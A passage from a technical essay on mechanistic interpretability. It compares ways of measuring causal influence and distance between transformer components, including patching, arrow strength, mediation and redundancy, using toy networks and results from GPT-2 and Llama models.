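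Whether an effect is visible can depend on the choice of $S$. Suppose $B$ and another component $Z$ are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $C$ is 1 exactly when they differ. Flipping $B$ then flips $C$ on every input. But over many inputs, $C$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value $B$ has, so the flow is one bit if the researcher holds $Z$ fixed and zero otherwise. The patching measure detects the effect without holding $Z$ fixed, because it compares $C$ before and after the patch on the same input.

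Holding $Z$ fixed doesn't help if $B$ is a copy of $Z$, since that fixes $B$ as well and leaves nothing to vary. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, therefore intervene on the arrow from $B$ to $C$ instead of on $B$ itself. They cut the arrow and feed $C$ an independent random draw from $B$'s usual distribution, while $B$ keeps its real value for every other purpose. The strength of the arrow is the divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut:

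$$\mathfrak{C}_{B \to C} = D_{KL}\big(P \,\big\|\, P_{cut}\big), \qquad P_{cut}(b, c, z) = P(b, z) \sum_{b'} P(c \mid b', z)\, P(b')$$

Path patching makes the same kind of cut with one alternative input at a time. The table compares the measures, in bits, on small networks of binary variables whose sources are fair coins.

| Network | Mutual information of $B$ and $C$ | Flow, nothing else fixed | Flow, other variables fixed | Strength of the arrow |
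|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ copies $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ and $C$ both copy $Z$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | no arrow |
| $C$ is 1 if $B$ and $Z$ differ; $B$ and $Z$ independent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C$ is 1 if $B$ and $Z$ differ; $B$ copies $Z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$ takes the majority of three copies of one bit, one of which is $B$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth network resembles a typical transformer, where the components that feed a given receiver mostly take input from the same residual stream and are rarely independent. In this network, only the arrow strength detects the connection. Janzing and colleagues prove that the arrow strength is at least the mutual information of $B$ and $C$ given $C$'s other inputs, and equals it when $B$ is independent of those inputs.

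In the majority network, every interventional measure gives zero because $B$ has backups, just as noising one of two redundant components has no effect. Cutting all three arrows together gives the full bit, but a table of pairwise strengths cannot show this.

Arrow strength also doesn't distinguish whether a variable generated the information it passes on or inherited it from its own causes, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out. This seems harmless for measuring nearness, because a chunk of gas that passes on a pressure wave is as close to its neighbour as one in which the wave began.

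A more serious obstacle is that networks are deterministic. Janzing and colleagues find that arrow strength becomes infinite as the noise between two continuous variables goes to zero. In a network, the inputs to a component together determine its output exactly, so any connection that regularly makes a difference has infinite strength. Sorting the activations into bins or adding noise makes the strengths finite, but their scale then depends on the bin width or the amount of noise. The measurements on real models described below mostly use the size of a change instead, which needs no bins.

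### Candidate distances on three components

In mathematics, a distance must meet four conditions: it is never negative, it is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going directly from $A$ to $C$ is never longer than going through any $B$. The Lightcone Theorem relies on the last condition, the triangle inequality, to ensure that distant regions share no random draws.

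Strengths multiply along a chain. If a unit change in $A$ changes $B$ by 0.8, and a unit change in $B$ changes $C$ by 0.5, the effect of $A$ on $C$ through $B$ is 0.4. Distances should add, and the negative logarithm turns products into sums, so the obvious candidate is $d = -\ln(\text{strength})$. This distance is 0 when the strength is 1 and grows to infinity as the strength falls to 0.

Now add a direct effect of 0.1 from $A$ to $C$, and let all three components respond linearly:

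```
            B
     0.8 ↗     ↘ 0.5
        A  ────→  C
            0.1
```

$A$ is 0.22 from $B$, and $B$ is 0.69 from $C$. The direct effect alone puts $A$ and $C$ 2.30 apart, which violates the triangle inequality because the path through $B$ is only 0.92 long. Defining the distance as the length of the shortest path removes the violation and gives 0.92. The total effect is the sum of the effect through $B$ and the direct effect, $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$, which gives a distance of 0.69. This is less than the shortest path because the effects of the two routes add.

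If the direct effect is −0.4 instead, the two routes cancel and the total effect is zero. $A$ and $C$ are then infinitely far apart although both steps between them are short, so the triangle inequality fails. It also fails for any other direct effect between −0.8 and 0, because the total effect is then weaker than the effect through $B$ alone.

| Distance from $A$ to $C$ | Direct effect 0.1 | Direct effect −0.4 |
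|---|---|---|
| From the direct effect | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Shortest path | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| From the total effect | 0.69 | infinite |
| From the sum of all routes, ignoring signs | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The infinite distance can be useful. When the routes cancel and the only other influences on $B$ and $C$ are independent noise, $A$ and $C$ are statistically independent. Someone choosing variables with no incidental overlap would want to know this, and the shortest path doesn't show it. But a researcher who holds $B$ fixed will find that $A$ strongly affects $C$, and in a nonlinear network the routes may cancel on some inputs and not on others.

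The shortest path can also overestimate a distance. Suppose $A$ affects $C$ through a thousand neurons, each of which passes on a thousandth of a unit. Every path has length 6.9, but the total effect is 1, so the total-effect distance is 0. This is a realistic concern in a transformer, where the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

The measure in the last row of the table avoids both problems by adding up the absolute strengths of all the routes. Joining any route from $A$ to $B$ with any route from $B$ to $C$ makes a route from $A$ to $C$, so the sum for $A$ and $C$ is at least the product of the other two sums, and the triangle inequality always holds. In a linear network the sum is also never smaller than the total effect, so a large distance guarantees a weak influence, although this guarantee could be criticized as trivial because it holds by definition. However, the sum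 grows quickly. If every layer had a direct strength of 0.5 on every later layer, the sum would exceed 1 for any two layers with at least two others between them, and their distance would be negative.

### Units, direction and components in the same layer

A change of units can also make a distance negative. If someone multiplied $B$'s output by 10 and divided every weight applied to it by 10, the network would behave exactly as before. But the effect of $A$ on $B$ would now be 8, a distance of −2.08, and the effect of $B$ on $C$ would be 0.05, a distance of 3.00. The path from $A$ to $C$ through $B$ would still have length 0.92 because the factors of 10 cancel. A path's length therefore depends on the units of its two endpoints, but not on those of the components between them.

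Measuring each component in units of its own standard deviation removes the arbitrary choice of units. Janzing and colleagues note that in linear models where the sender is independent of the receiver's other inputs, the squared effect is then the fraction of the receiver's variance that comes from the sender. It can't exceed 1 in that case, but it can when the inputs are correlated and partly cancel. Patching instead settles the sender's units by giving the sender a value it takes on a real input. Researchers then usually divide the change in the receiver by the receiver's ordinary output size. This ratio can also exceed 1, so a distance based on it needs a rule for such cases, such as treating every strength above 1 as a distance of 0.

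Symmetry is harder to obtain. In a forward pass, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so the distance from $C$ back to $A$ is infinite under every candidate definition. Ay and Polani accept this asymmetry in their measure, reasoning that causation has a direction. In the theory of natural latents, however, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are interchangeable. A researcher could get a symmetric distance by taking the smaller of the two directed distances, since an average would always be infinite.

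This still leaves out components in the same layer. Two heads in one layer compute in parallel and cannot affect each other, so they are infinitely far apart in both directions, even if they are exact duplicates. Choosing such duplicates as $X_1$ and $X_2$ because of their infinite distance would give the degenerate case in which the natural latent is the whole of $X_1$. The triangle inequality also fails. If $A$ affects each head with strength 0.8, both heads are 0.22 from $A$ but infinitely far from each other.

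Letting paths run against the arrows fixes this. The path from one head back to $A$ and forward to the other has length 0.45, and the resulting distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as long as no single step has a negative length. But it also connects any two heads that feed the same later component, even if they are independent of each other. No adjustment can avoid this entirely, because each head shares information with the component but not with the other head. Any measure that is finite for dependent pairs and infinite for independent ones must therefore break the triangle inequality.

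When choosing distant variables, wrongly calling two heads near is less harmful than wrongly calling them far, because it only removes a usable pair from consideration. But few pairs may be left. All components of a transformer ultimately read from the same token embeddings (the vectors with which the residual stream begins), so undirected paths connect all of them, and many of these paths may be short.

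### Influence graphs in trained networks

These distances can separate near from far if real networks have a few strong connections and many weak ones. Such a network has neighbourhoods, and most of the candidate distances will give roughly the same ones. If the strengths are all similar, the candidates can differ widely, and none of them will separate near from far in a very meaningful way.

An early attempt to draw such a graph for a whole network had mixed results. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in each layer's activations that have separate effects on the next layer. They used these directions as the graph's nodes instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find them, they dropped directions that hardly vary across the data, rescaled the rest to equal variance, and rotated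 the result to line up with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. They then used integrated gradients to measure how much each node influences each node in the next layer, and took the root mean square over the data so that positive and negative influences would not cancel.

To group the features into modules, they gave each edge of strength $E$ the weight $\ln(E/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the weakest edge that the network needs to perform well. This weight is the logarithmic distance with its sign reversed and a constant added, so features that are close together get heavy edges.

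The graphs were clearest in small networks. For an image classifier with two hidden layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One chain of strong edges ran from the pixels to the output and separated animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set a feature on this chain to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had identified what it does. They also trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113, a task that such networks solve with waves of a few frequencies. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in the simplest transformer, but less clearly in the others.

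In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove between 80% and 95% of the interactions before the model's loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. The remaining interactions were still dense, and the researchers could make little sense of them, apart from a few that carry information about a token's position. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, did almost as well. The researchers therefore found neighbourhoods with this method in toy networks but not in GPT-2 Small, and they conclude that it is not applicable to large language models in its current form.

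Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, obtained a sparser picture with the neurons themselves as nodes. They studied four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Because the residual stream is a sum, each earlier neuron or attention output contributes a separate term to a neuron's input. They scored each one by how much its term varies:

$$R_{s \to i} = \langle w_i, u_s \rangle^2 \, \text{Var}(\hat{c}_s)$$

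Here $w_i$ is the direction that neuron $i$ reads, $u_s$ is the direction that component $s$ writes, and $\hat{c}_s$ is how strongly $s$ is active after layer normalization. The first factor resembles the composition score described earlier, and the second reflects the component's activity on actual text. The score is observational, so they tested it with an intervention. For each neuron, they kept the top-ranked components and replaced each of the others' contributions with its average.

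With only 5% of the earlier components kept, the altered input still predicted whether a neuron would be active, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active case ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. Keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86. The layers just before a neuron supplied a disproportionate share of its important inputs, but some layers influenced many later ones.

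A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small can take input from more than 42,000 earlier neurons and attention outputs, so 5% is still over 2,000 inputs. With that many connections per neuron, counting edges would again put nearly everything within a few steps, so a distance has to use the strengths of the connections. The test also covers only direct effects. Knittel and Pfister also applied the restrictions to all layers at once, so that errors could accumulate. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron then lost its advantage somewhere between 5% and 25% of inputs, depending on the model, compared with keeping the most variable components. They add that they have shown that the selected inputs are sufficient, not that they are necessary.

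Measurements between whole layers include indirect effects. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer $s$ at a time and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\big\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\big\|}{\big\|h_{l+1} - h_l\big\|}$$

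$h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ in the ordinary run, and $\bar{h}_l$ is the same stream when layer $s$ is skipped. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, so an effect counts even if it occurs only once.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers mattered just as much for the prediction, so by this measure they are near the output but far from one another. Csordás and colleagues also measured direct effects by removing a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer without letting the change spread. Few pairs of layers had strong direct effects, and some of those pairs were many layers apart.

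Signs also matter in this model. In much of the first half of the network, a layer's contribution tends to point against the current residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing what is there. The stream holds many features at once, so this doesn't prove that any particular component's signal disappears. But it makes the cancellation in the three-component example a practical concern, particularly in that half, where influence is strongest.

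The contrast between the halves recurs in other models. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found it in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 28 to 64 layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in models trained on protein sequences, skipping early layers usually affects later ones more than skipping late layers does, although some of these models also have a stretch of early layers with little effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the largest downstream changes when they removed components from the middle layers. The profile differs between models, but in all of them the same number of layers can correspond to different amounts of influence.

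Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much of this structure comes from training. For two adjacent layers, they compared the second layer's update with and without the first, and divided the difference by the size of the update. Across seven models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, this ratio averaged 0.52 to 0.80 after training, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 at initialization or the earliest available checkpoint. On the logarithmic scale, the distance between neighbouring layers fell from 0.84–1.20 to 0.22–0.65. Even in a network that has learned little or nothing, one layer substantially influences the next, so a threshold for "near" should lie above this background level.

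Some influence comes from layers acting together, and a distance between pairs cannot represent it, even if that distance satisfies the axioms. Kim and Lim isolated the part of a layer's update that appears only when two earlier layers are both present, by subtracting everything that either produces without the other. After training, this part was 0.36 to 0.74 times the size of the full update. Deleting it, or the corresponding part for larger groups of layers, harmed the model's predictions more than deleting a random vector of the same length, in every model and for every group size.

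Kim and Lim also compared influence with similarity and found that, in all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to interact less. *From Words to Amino Acids* describes the same association in protein models, where the layers that can be skipped with little effect on later ones also have very similar representations. A researcher who looks for distant variables by choosing layers with little influence on each other will therefore tend to pick near-copies. The two measures can still disagree, and in one of the seven models, Amber-7B, they gave different answers about which layers to remove. Before using a pair with weak influence as $X_1$ and $X_2$, the researcher needs to check separately how much the two activations have in common.

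## Two meanings of mediation

Researchers who study natural latents and researchers who run patching experiments both look for "mediators", but they use the word differently. A natural latent has to account for everything that two distant components have in common. In patching studies, a mediator is a component that passes on an effect from the input to the output. A mediator in one sense is often not a mediator in the other, even though the shared term makes patching studies seem to supply candidates for natural latents.

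### Screening off and carrying an effect

The mediation condition has a precursor in philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* explains, Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that two correlated, simultaneous events $E_1$ and $E_2$ have an earlier common cause $C$ that makes them independent:

$$\Pr(E_1 \,\&\, E_2 \mid C) = \Pr(E_1 \mid C)\,\Pr(E_2 \mid C)$$

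The same equation holds given that $C$ does not occur. The cause then "screens off" one event from the other. Wentworth and Lorell keep the independence but drop the causal claim. They draw the mediation condition with arrows from $\Lambda$ to $X_1$ and $X_2$, as in a causal diagram, but the arrows mean only that the joint distribution factorizes this way. $\Lambda$ may be a cause of both variables, a step between them, or a summary that exists only in someone's model. In the last case, the system contains no $\Lambda$ for a researcher to patch.

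The other meaning comes from causal mediation analysis. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses the example of an educational programme $T$ that affects a student's exam score $Y$, partly by changing how much homework $B$ the student does. The part of the effect that homework carries is the natural indirect effect:

$$NIE = E\big[Y_{0,B_1}\big] - E\big[Y_{0,B_0}\big]$$

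Here $Y_{0,B_1}$ is the score of a student who is not in the programme but does as much homework as he or she would have done in it. For the natural direct effect, the student instead joins the programme but does only as much homework as he or she would have done without it. Suppose the programme adds two hours of homework a week, each hour adds 3 points, and better teaching adds another 4. The indirect effect is then 6 points, the direct effect is 4, and the total is 10. Homework is a mediator because 6 of the 10 points come from the extra homework. It does not screen off the programme from the score, because two students who do equal amounts of homework will still tend to score differently if only one is in the programme.

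Nobody can observe the same student both in the programme and out of it. Pearl recounts that researchers therefore regarded natural effects as empirically meaningless and neglected them for nine years after 1992. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same model on both the clean and the corrupted input. Denoising a component keeps the input corrupted but gives the component the value it would have had on the clean input, which measures exactly Pearl's indirect effect.

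In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) organize much of interpretability research around this idea. They call any node between the input and the output of a causal graph a "mediator", and they measure how much it matters by its indirect effect. Almost every component of a network is a mediator in this sense, but very few variables screen off two others from each other.

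### Three small graphs

The difference is easiest to see with a middle variable $B$ and two outer variables, all of them either 0 or 1:

```
    common cause         chain            chain with a bypass

         B
       ↙   ↘         X₁ → B → X₂            X₁ → B → X₂
     X₁     X₂                               │         ↑

└─────────┘
```

In the first graph, $B$ is a fair coin, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ each copy it with a 10% chance of error. In the second, $X_1$ is the fair coin, $B$ copies $X_1$, and $X_2$ copies $B$, each with a 10% chance of error. In the third, $X_1$ and $B$ work as in the second, but $X_2$ copies $X_1$ half of the time and $B$ the other half, without error. The effects in the table are the percentage-point changes in the probability that $X_2$ is 1 when someone switches $X_1$ from 0 to 1.

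| Graph | Information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$ (bits) | Still shared once $B$ is known (bits) | Total effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$ | Part carried by $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.32 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Chain with a bypass | 0.71 | 0.19 | 90 | 40 |

When $B$ is a common cause of $X_1$ and $X_2$, it screens off $X_1$ from $X_2$ but carries no effect between them, because neither affects the other. In the chain, $B$ is a mediator in both senses. In the chain with a bypass, $B$ carries much of the effect, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share 0.19 bits of information once $B$ is known.

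The first two graphs have exactly the same joint distribution, so no amount of observational data could distinguish them. Pearl similarly notes that if homework influenced who joins the programme, rather than the reverse, the indirect effect would be zero, but a regression would still show an indirect effect because the two would still be correlated. The mediation condition treats both graphs alike, which is correct for its purposes because it concerns only what can be inferred about one variable from another.

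The second and third graphs differ in whether $B$ screens off the outer variables, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that telling such graphs apart requires path patching. Patching $B$ itself doesn't help much, because $B$ affects $X_2$ in all three graphs, by 80 points in the first two and by 50 in the third. A researcher who finds that a component strongly affects a later one still doesn't know which of the three graphs applies.

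### The bypass in every transformer

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe that the third graph applies to every component of a transformer because of the residual stream. The stream continues past each component, so earlier outputs can reach later layers without going through that component. For an attention head, the paths around it also include the other heads in the same layer.

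The longest bypass is the direct path from input to output, which skips every layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Even a head that carried all the model's other information about the next token would not screen off the input from the output.

These side routes are not negligible. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite earlier findings that a small set of fairly shallow paths often contributes most of the effect in residual networks. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that residual connections let training form an ensemble of shallow sub-networks, which would help explain why language models keep working when researchers disable or swap whole layers. If this is right, substantial information flows around most components.

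The bypass disappears if $B$ is the entire residual stream after some layer, which is a Markov blanket and so a mediator in both senses. But Mueller and colleagues warn that full layers encode many features and have many causal roles, so using them as mediators explains little.

The bypass also makes it ambiguous how much of an effect a component carries. For a component $B$, a clean input 1 and a corrupted input 0, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

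$$INT = Y_{1,B_1} - Y_{0,B_1} - Y_{1,B_0} + Y_{0,B_0}$$

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the bypass switches from corrupted to clean. It is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, but transformers often don't. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, using corrupted prompts in which no name is repeated. Denoising one head that copies the right name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head. Noising the same head lowered it by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281.

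Nine other heads, which detect the repeated name or help to do so, showed the reverse. They had little effect in denoising, but all nine were among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads in noising. In GPT-2 Medium, the rankings of heads by the two measures correlated at only 0.15 on this task. So even in the causal sense, a component can be an important mediator in one state of the network and a minor one in another.

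### What the absence of a causal link implies

If two quantities are not causally linked, we can safely infer that they are independent, so neither carries information about the other. The philosopher David Papineau calls two quantities causally linked if one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or if they have a common cause. A common effect does not count. In a network, two components are therefore independent if they depend on separate parts of the input that are independent of each other.

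Transformers rarely meet these conditions. If patching $X_1$ never changes $X_2$, and patching $X_2$ never changes $X_1$, neither causes the other, but they may still have a common cause, as the counts of ducks and shadows do. Two components that process different sentences may be correlated because the sentences come from a text on one topic. To rule this out, a researcher would have to sample the parts of each prompt independently.

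A researcher who uses patching to look for a latent can mistake a common effect for one. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coins and both feed into a component that outputs 1 exactly when they differ. Patching either coin always changes this component, so it might seem to connect them. But given the component's value, $X_1$ completely determines $X_2$. Choosing the component as $\Lambda$ would therefore give an error of one bit in the mediation condition, whereas a constant would satisfy the condition exactly. Pearl explains that controlling for a variable only compares cases in which it has the same value, which leaves the paths through it active and can create correlations among its causes.

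The safe inference does not work in reverse, since two components can be independent even when one influences the other, for example when the effects along different routes cancel. Many methods for learning causal structure from data rule out such cases by assuming "faithfulness", which means that the only independences are those that follow from the structure of the causal graph. *Graphical Causal Models* defends this assumption by arguing that exceptions need an elaborate coincidence among the probabilities, which almost any small change would destroy. This argument is less reassuring for a trained network than for a natural system, because training adjusts all the weights together, and evidence that some heads and layers erase earlier outputs suggests that networks may learn near-cancellation.

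### A message that vanishes and reappears

Influence without shared information can also occur when nothing cancels. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?* (2020), study a system that has to deliver a message $M$, a single random bit. A second random bit, $Z$, is independent of $M$. One node computes $M \oplus Z$, which is 1 exactly when the two bits differ, and another passes on $Z$:

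```
    M ──→ first node  ─── M⊕Z ───→
              ↑                     receiver ──→ M
    Z ──→ second node ───  Z  ───→
    │         
    └───→ (also to the first node)
```

The receiver recovers $M$ by XORing its two inputs, since $(M \oplus Z) \oplus Z = M$. Because $Z$ is a fair coin, neither input alone has any mutual information with $M$, even though the receiver's output has as much as the original message.

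Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover want a definition of information flow that avoids such gaps. If the output depends on $M$, an unbroken path of edges that carry information about $M$ should connect the input to the output. Their earlier definition, from *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019), achieves this because it counts an edge as carrying information about $M$ if its value is informative about $M$ given some set of other values sent at the same time. $M \oplus Z$ qualifies because it reveals $M$ when combined with $Z$. But $Z$ qualifies for the same reason, so under this definition the second node sends out information about $M$ even though it never received $M$.

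To exclude $Z$, they turn to counterfactuals. They write the value on an edge as $g(M, W)$, where $W$ stands for all other sources of randomness. The message has counterfactual causal influence on the edge if, for some possible $w$, there are two messages $m$ and $m'$ such that

$$g(m, w) \neq g(m', w)$$

That is, changing the message alone would change the value in at least some circumstances. $M \oplus Z$ passes this test and $Z$ fails it. The test closely resembles patching. It guarantees an unbroken path, and no node can send out influence that it has not received. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover also prove a version of the safe inference above: if $M$ is independent of $W$ and has no influence on a value, that value contains no information about $M$. This follows because the value is then a function of $W$ alone, and $W$ is independent of $M$.

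They then show that no observational measure can replace this test. In their counterexample, a single node sends $M \oplus Z$ along an upper route and $Z$ along a lower one, with a relay on each. If $M$ is 0, the two routes always carry equal bits, and if $M$ is 1, they always carry opposite bits. Either way, each route is equally likely to carry 0 or 1. Exchanging the routes therefore leaves the joint distribution of the message and all transmitted values unchanged. An observational measure depends only on that distribution, so it must give both routes the same result. If the measure guarantees an unbroken path, it must count at least one route as carrying the message, and therefore both, even though $M$ does not influence the lower route. Any such measure will therefore sometimes include edges that the message does not influence.

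This result shows that observational and interventional measures can disagree, but not how often they do in trained networks. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of measure on small classifiers. They estimated how much information each edge carried about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, and weighted this by the strength of the connection. They then deleted the edge and measured how much less information the output carried about the attribute. In networks with one hidden layer of three neurons, deleting edges with more information flow tended to reduce the bias more, although the scatter was large. In a network with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on handwritten digits, the relationship was very weak. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single edge rarely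 matters much in a network of that size, and language models are much larger.

The counterfactual test can also mislead. In another of Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover's examples, a node sends $M \oplus Z$, but no other part of the system keeps $Z$. Flipping $M$ still flips the transmitted bit every time, so $M$ influences every edge on this route, but without $Z$ no later node can recover anything about $M$. Patching would classify the two ends of such a route as near, although they are statistically independent. This is probably less common in transformers, because an early signal like $Z$ stays available in the residual stream until something erases it. However, a component that reads only a few directions of the stream may still have no access to $Z$.

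### How far patching can test the mediation condition

Patching can establish the mediation condition in one case. Suppose a researcher holds $B$ fixed, patches $X_1$, and finds that $X_2$ never changes, for any input or any value of $B$. Then no path from $X_1$ to $X_2$ bypasses $B$. If the other causes of $X_2$ are also independent of $X_1$ and $B$, then $B$ screens off $X_1$ from $X_2$. Transformers are unlikely to satisfy either requirement exactly, because of the residual stream.

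A small remaining direct effect does not guarantee a small error in the mediation condition. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin and let $B$ copy it with 10% errors, as before, but now let $X_2 = B + 0.001\,X_1$. The direct effect of $X_1$ is a thousandth of the effect of $B$, and most researchers running patching studies would ignore it. But if $B$ is known, the third decimal place of $X_2$ reveals $X_1$. Given $B$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore still share 0.47 bits of information, more than twice as much as in the third graph, where the direct effect was 500 times larger. Rounding $X_2$ to two decimals removes all of this shared information.

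Recording activations precisely can also make the condition too easy to satisfy. If a head's output, recorded to the last digit, is different for every input in the data, it identifies the input and therefore determines every other activation. The head then screens off all the other activations from one another, even if the network doesn't use those digits. Researchers who claim that a component satisfies the mediation condition therefore need to report how finely they recorded the activations or how much noise they added to them.

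The mediation condition can also hold when the direct effect is large. If $X_1$ reaches $X_2$ only in a form like $M \oplus Z$, with $Z$ lost, then patching $X_1$ changes $X_2$ on every input, but the two remain independent, so a constant $\Lambda$ satisfies the condition.

Patching is more useful for narrowing the search for $\Lambda$. A researcher can patch earlier components one at a time and record both $X_1$ and $X_2$ to find which components affect both. These shared causes are the natural places to look for what $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. The list of shared causes may omit some that have backups, and it will include some whose influence leaves no shared information. To test a candidate, the researcher has to examine how $X_1$ and $X_2$ vary together across many inputs on which the candidate has the same value.

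## Two meanings of redundancy

"Redundancy" is ambiguous in much the same way as "mediation". In the theory of natural latents, a latent is redundant over a set of variables if each of them alone determines it. In engineering, a part is redundant if the system still works without it, as when an aircraft can fly after losing an engine. Patching experiments test for redundancy in the engineering sense, because they disable a component and check whether the network still gives the right answer. A network can need both of two components even though they contain the same information, and it may still work after losing either one of two components that have no information in common.

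### Copies and spares

Suppose $\Lambda$ is a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, and two components $X_1$ and $X_2$ each copy it without error. A third component computes the network's output, which is either $X_1$ OR $X_2$ or $X_1$ AND $X_2$.

In ordinary runs, the two inputs always agree, so both gates output $\Lambda$, and recordings of the two networks would be identical. In both networks, $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent over $X_1$ and $X_2$. This means that $\Lambda$ can be determined from either component alone, and once $\Lambda$ is known, neither component gives further information about the other.

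Patching distinguishes the two networks. Let the clean input produce $(1,1)$ and the corrupted input $(0,0)$. Noising $X_1$ gives the gate the inputs $(0,1)$, and denoising it gives $(1,0)$. The OR gate outputs 1 for both, so noising has an effect of 0 and denoising an effect of 1. The AND gate outputs 0 for both, so the effects are reversed. $X_1$ is therefore redundant in the engineer's sense under OR but not under AND.

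If the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ to the same OR gate are instead independent coin flips, patching between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ has the same effects as before, because the gate's response to $(0,1)$ does not depend on how often that combination occurs. But the two components no longer share any information, so the natural latent is only a constant.

| Circuit | Information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Natural latent | Effect of noising $X_1$ | Effect of denoising $X_1$ |
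|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, inputs are copies | 1 bit | $\Lambda$ | 0 | 1 |
| AND, inputs are copies | 1 bit | $\Lambda$ | 1 | 0 |
| OR, inputs independent | 0 | a constant | 0 | 1 |
| AND, inputs independent | 0 | a constant | 1 | 0 |

The natural latent depends only on whether the inputs are copies, and the patching effects depend only on the gate, so neither can be inferred from the other.

The OR gate's spare also protects against only one kind of failure. The output stays at 1 if $X_1$ wrongly falls to 0 while $X_2$ is 1, but it changes if $X_1$ wrongly rises to 1 while $X_2$ is 0. If a researcher called $(0,0)$ the clean input and $(1,1)$ the corrupted one, the noising effect would be 1 and the denoising effect 0, the same as for AND with the original labels. On the logarithmic scale, one procedure gives an infinite distance from $X_1$ to the OR gate's output, and the other gives a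 distance of 0.

The two meanings still differ when effects are averaged over inputs. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) measures the causal power of a set of variables by the largest change in the average outcome that setting them can produce. For two variables, the redundant part is the smaller of the changes that each can produce alone. The synergistic part is the power that requires setting both. If each input of an OR gate is 1 with probability $p$, setting $X_1$ alone can change the average output by $1-p$, since it matters only when $X_2$ is 0. The redundant part is therefore $1-p$ and the synergistic part is $p$. For an AND gate, the two values are reversed. The results are the same whether the inputs are copies or independent, because setting $X_1$ leaves the distribution of $X_2$ unchanged.

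Jansma's redundancy can even be the opposite of the engineer's. When $p$ is close to 1, both inputs of the OR gate are usually 1, and either can fail without changing the output. An engineer would consider this gate very redundant, but in Jansma's terms its causal power is almost entirely synergistic, because changing the output usually requires setting both inputs to 0.

### Interaction as curvature

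The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. For the two gates, it is $0 - 1 = -1$ for OR and $1 - 0 = 1$ for AND.

In a real network, the size of the interaction depends on how far the patch moves things and how curved the network's response is. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the readout as a function of the residual stream $z$ to which the component writes. The four combinations of a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted bypass then place the stream at the corners of a parallelogram $P$ with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. The interaction is the effect of moving along $\delta_M$ when the bypass is clean, minus the effect of the same move when the bypass is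 corrupted. Each effect is the integral of a slope, and the difference between the slopes is the integral of a second derivative, so

$$INT = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |INT| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P} \big\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\big\|$$

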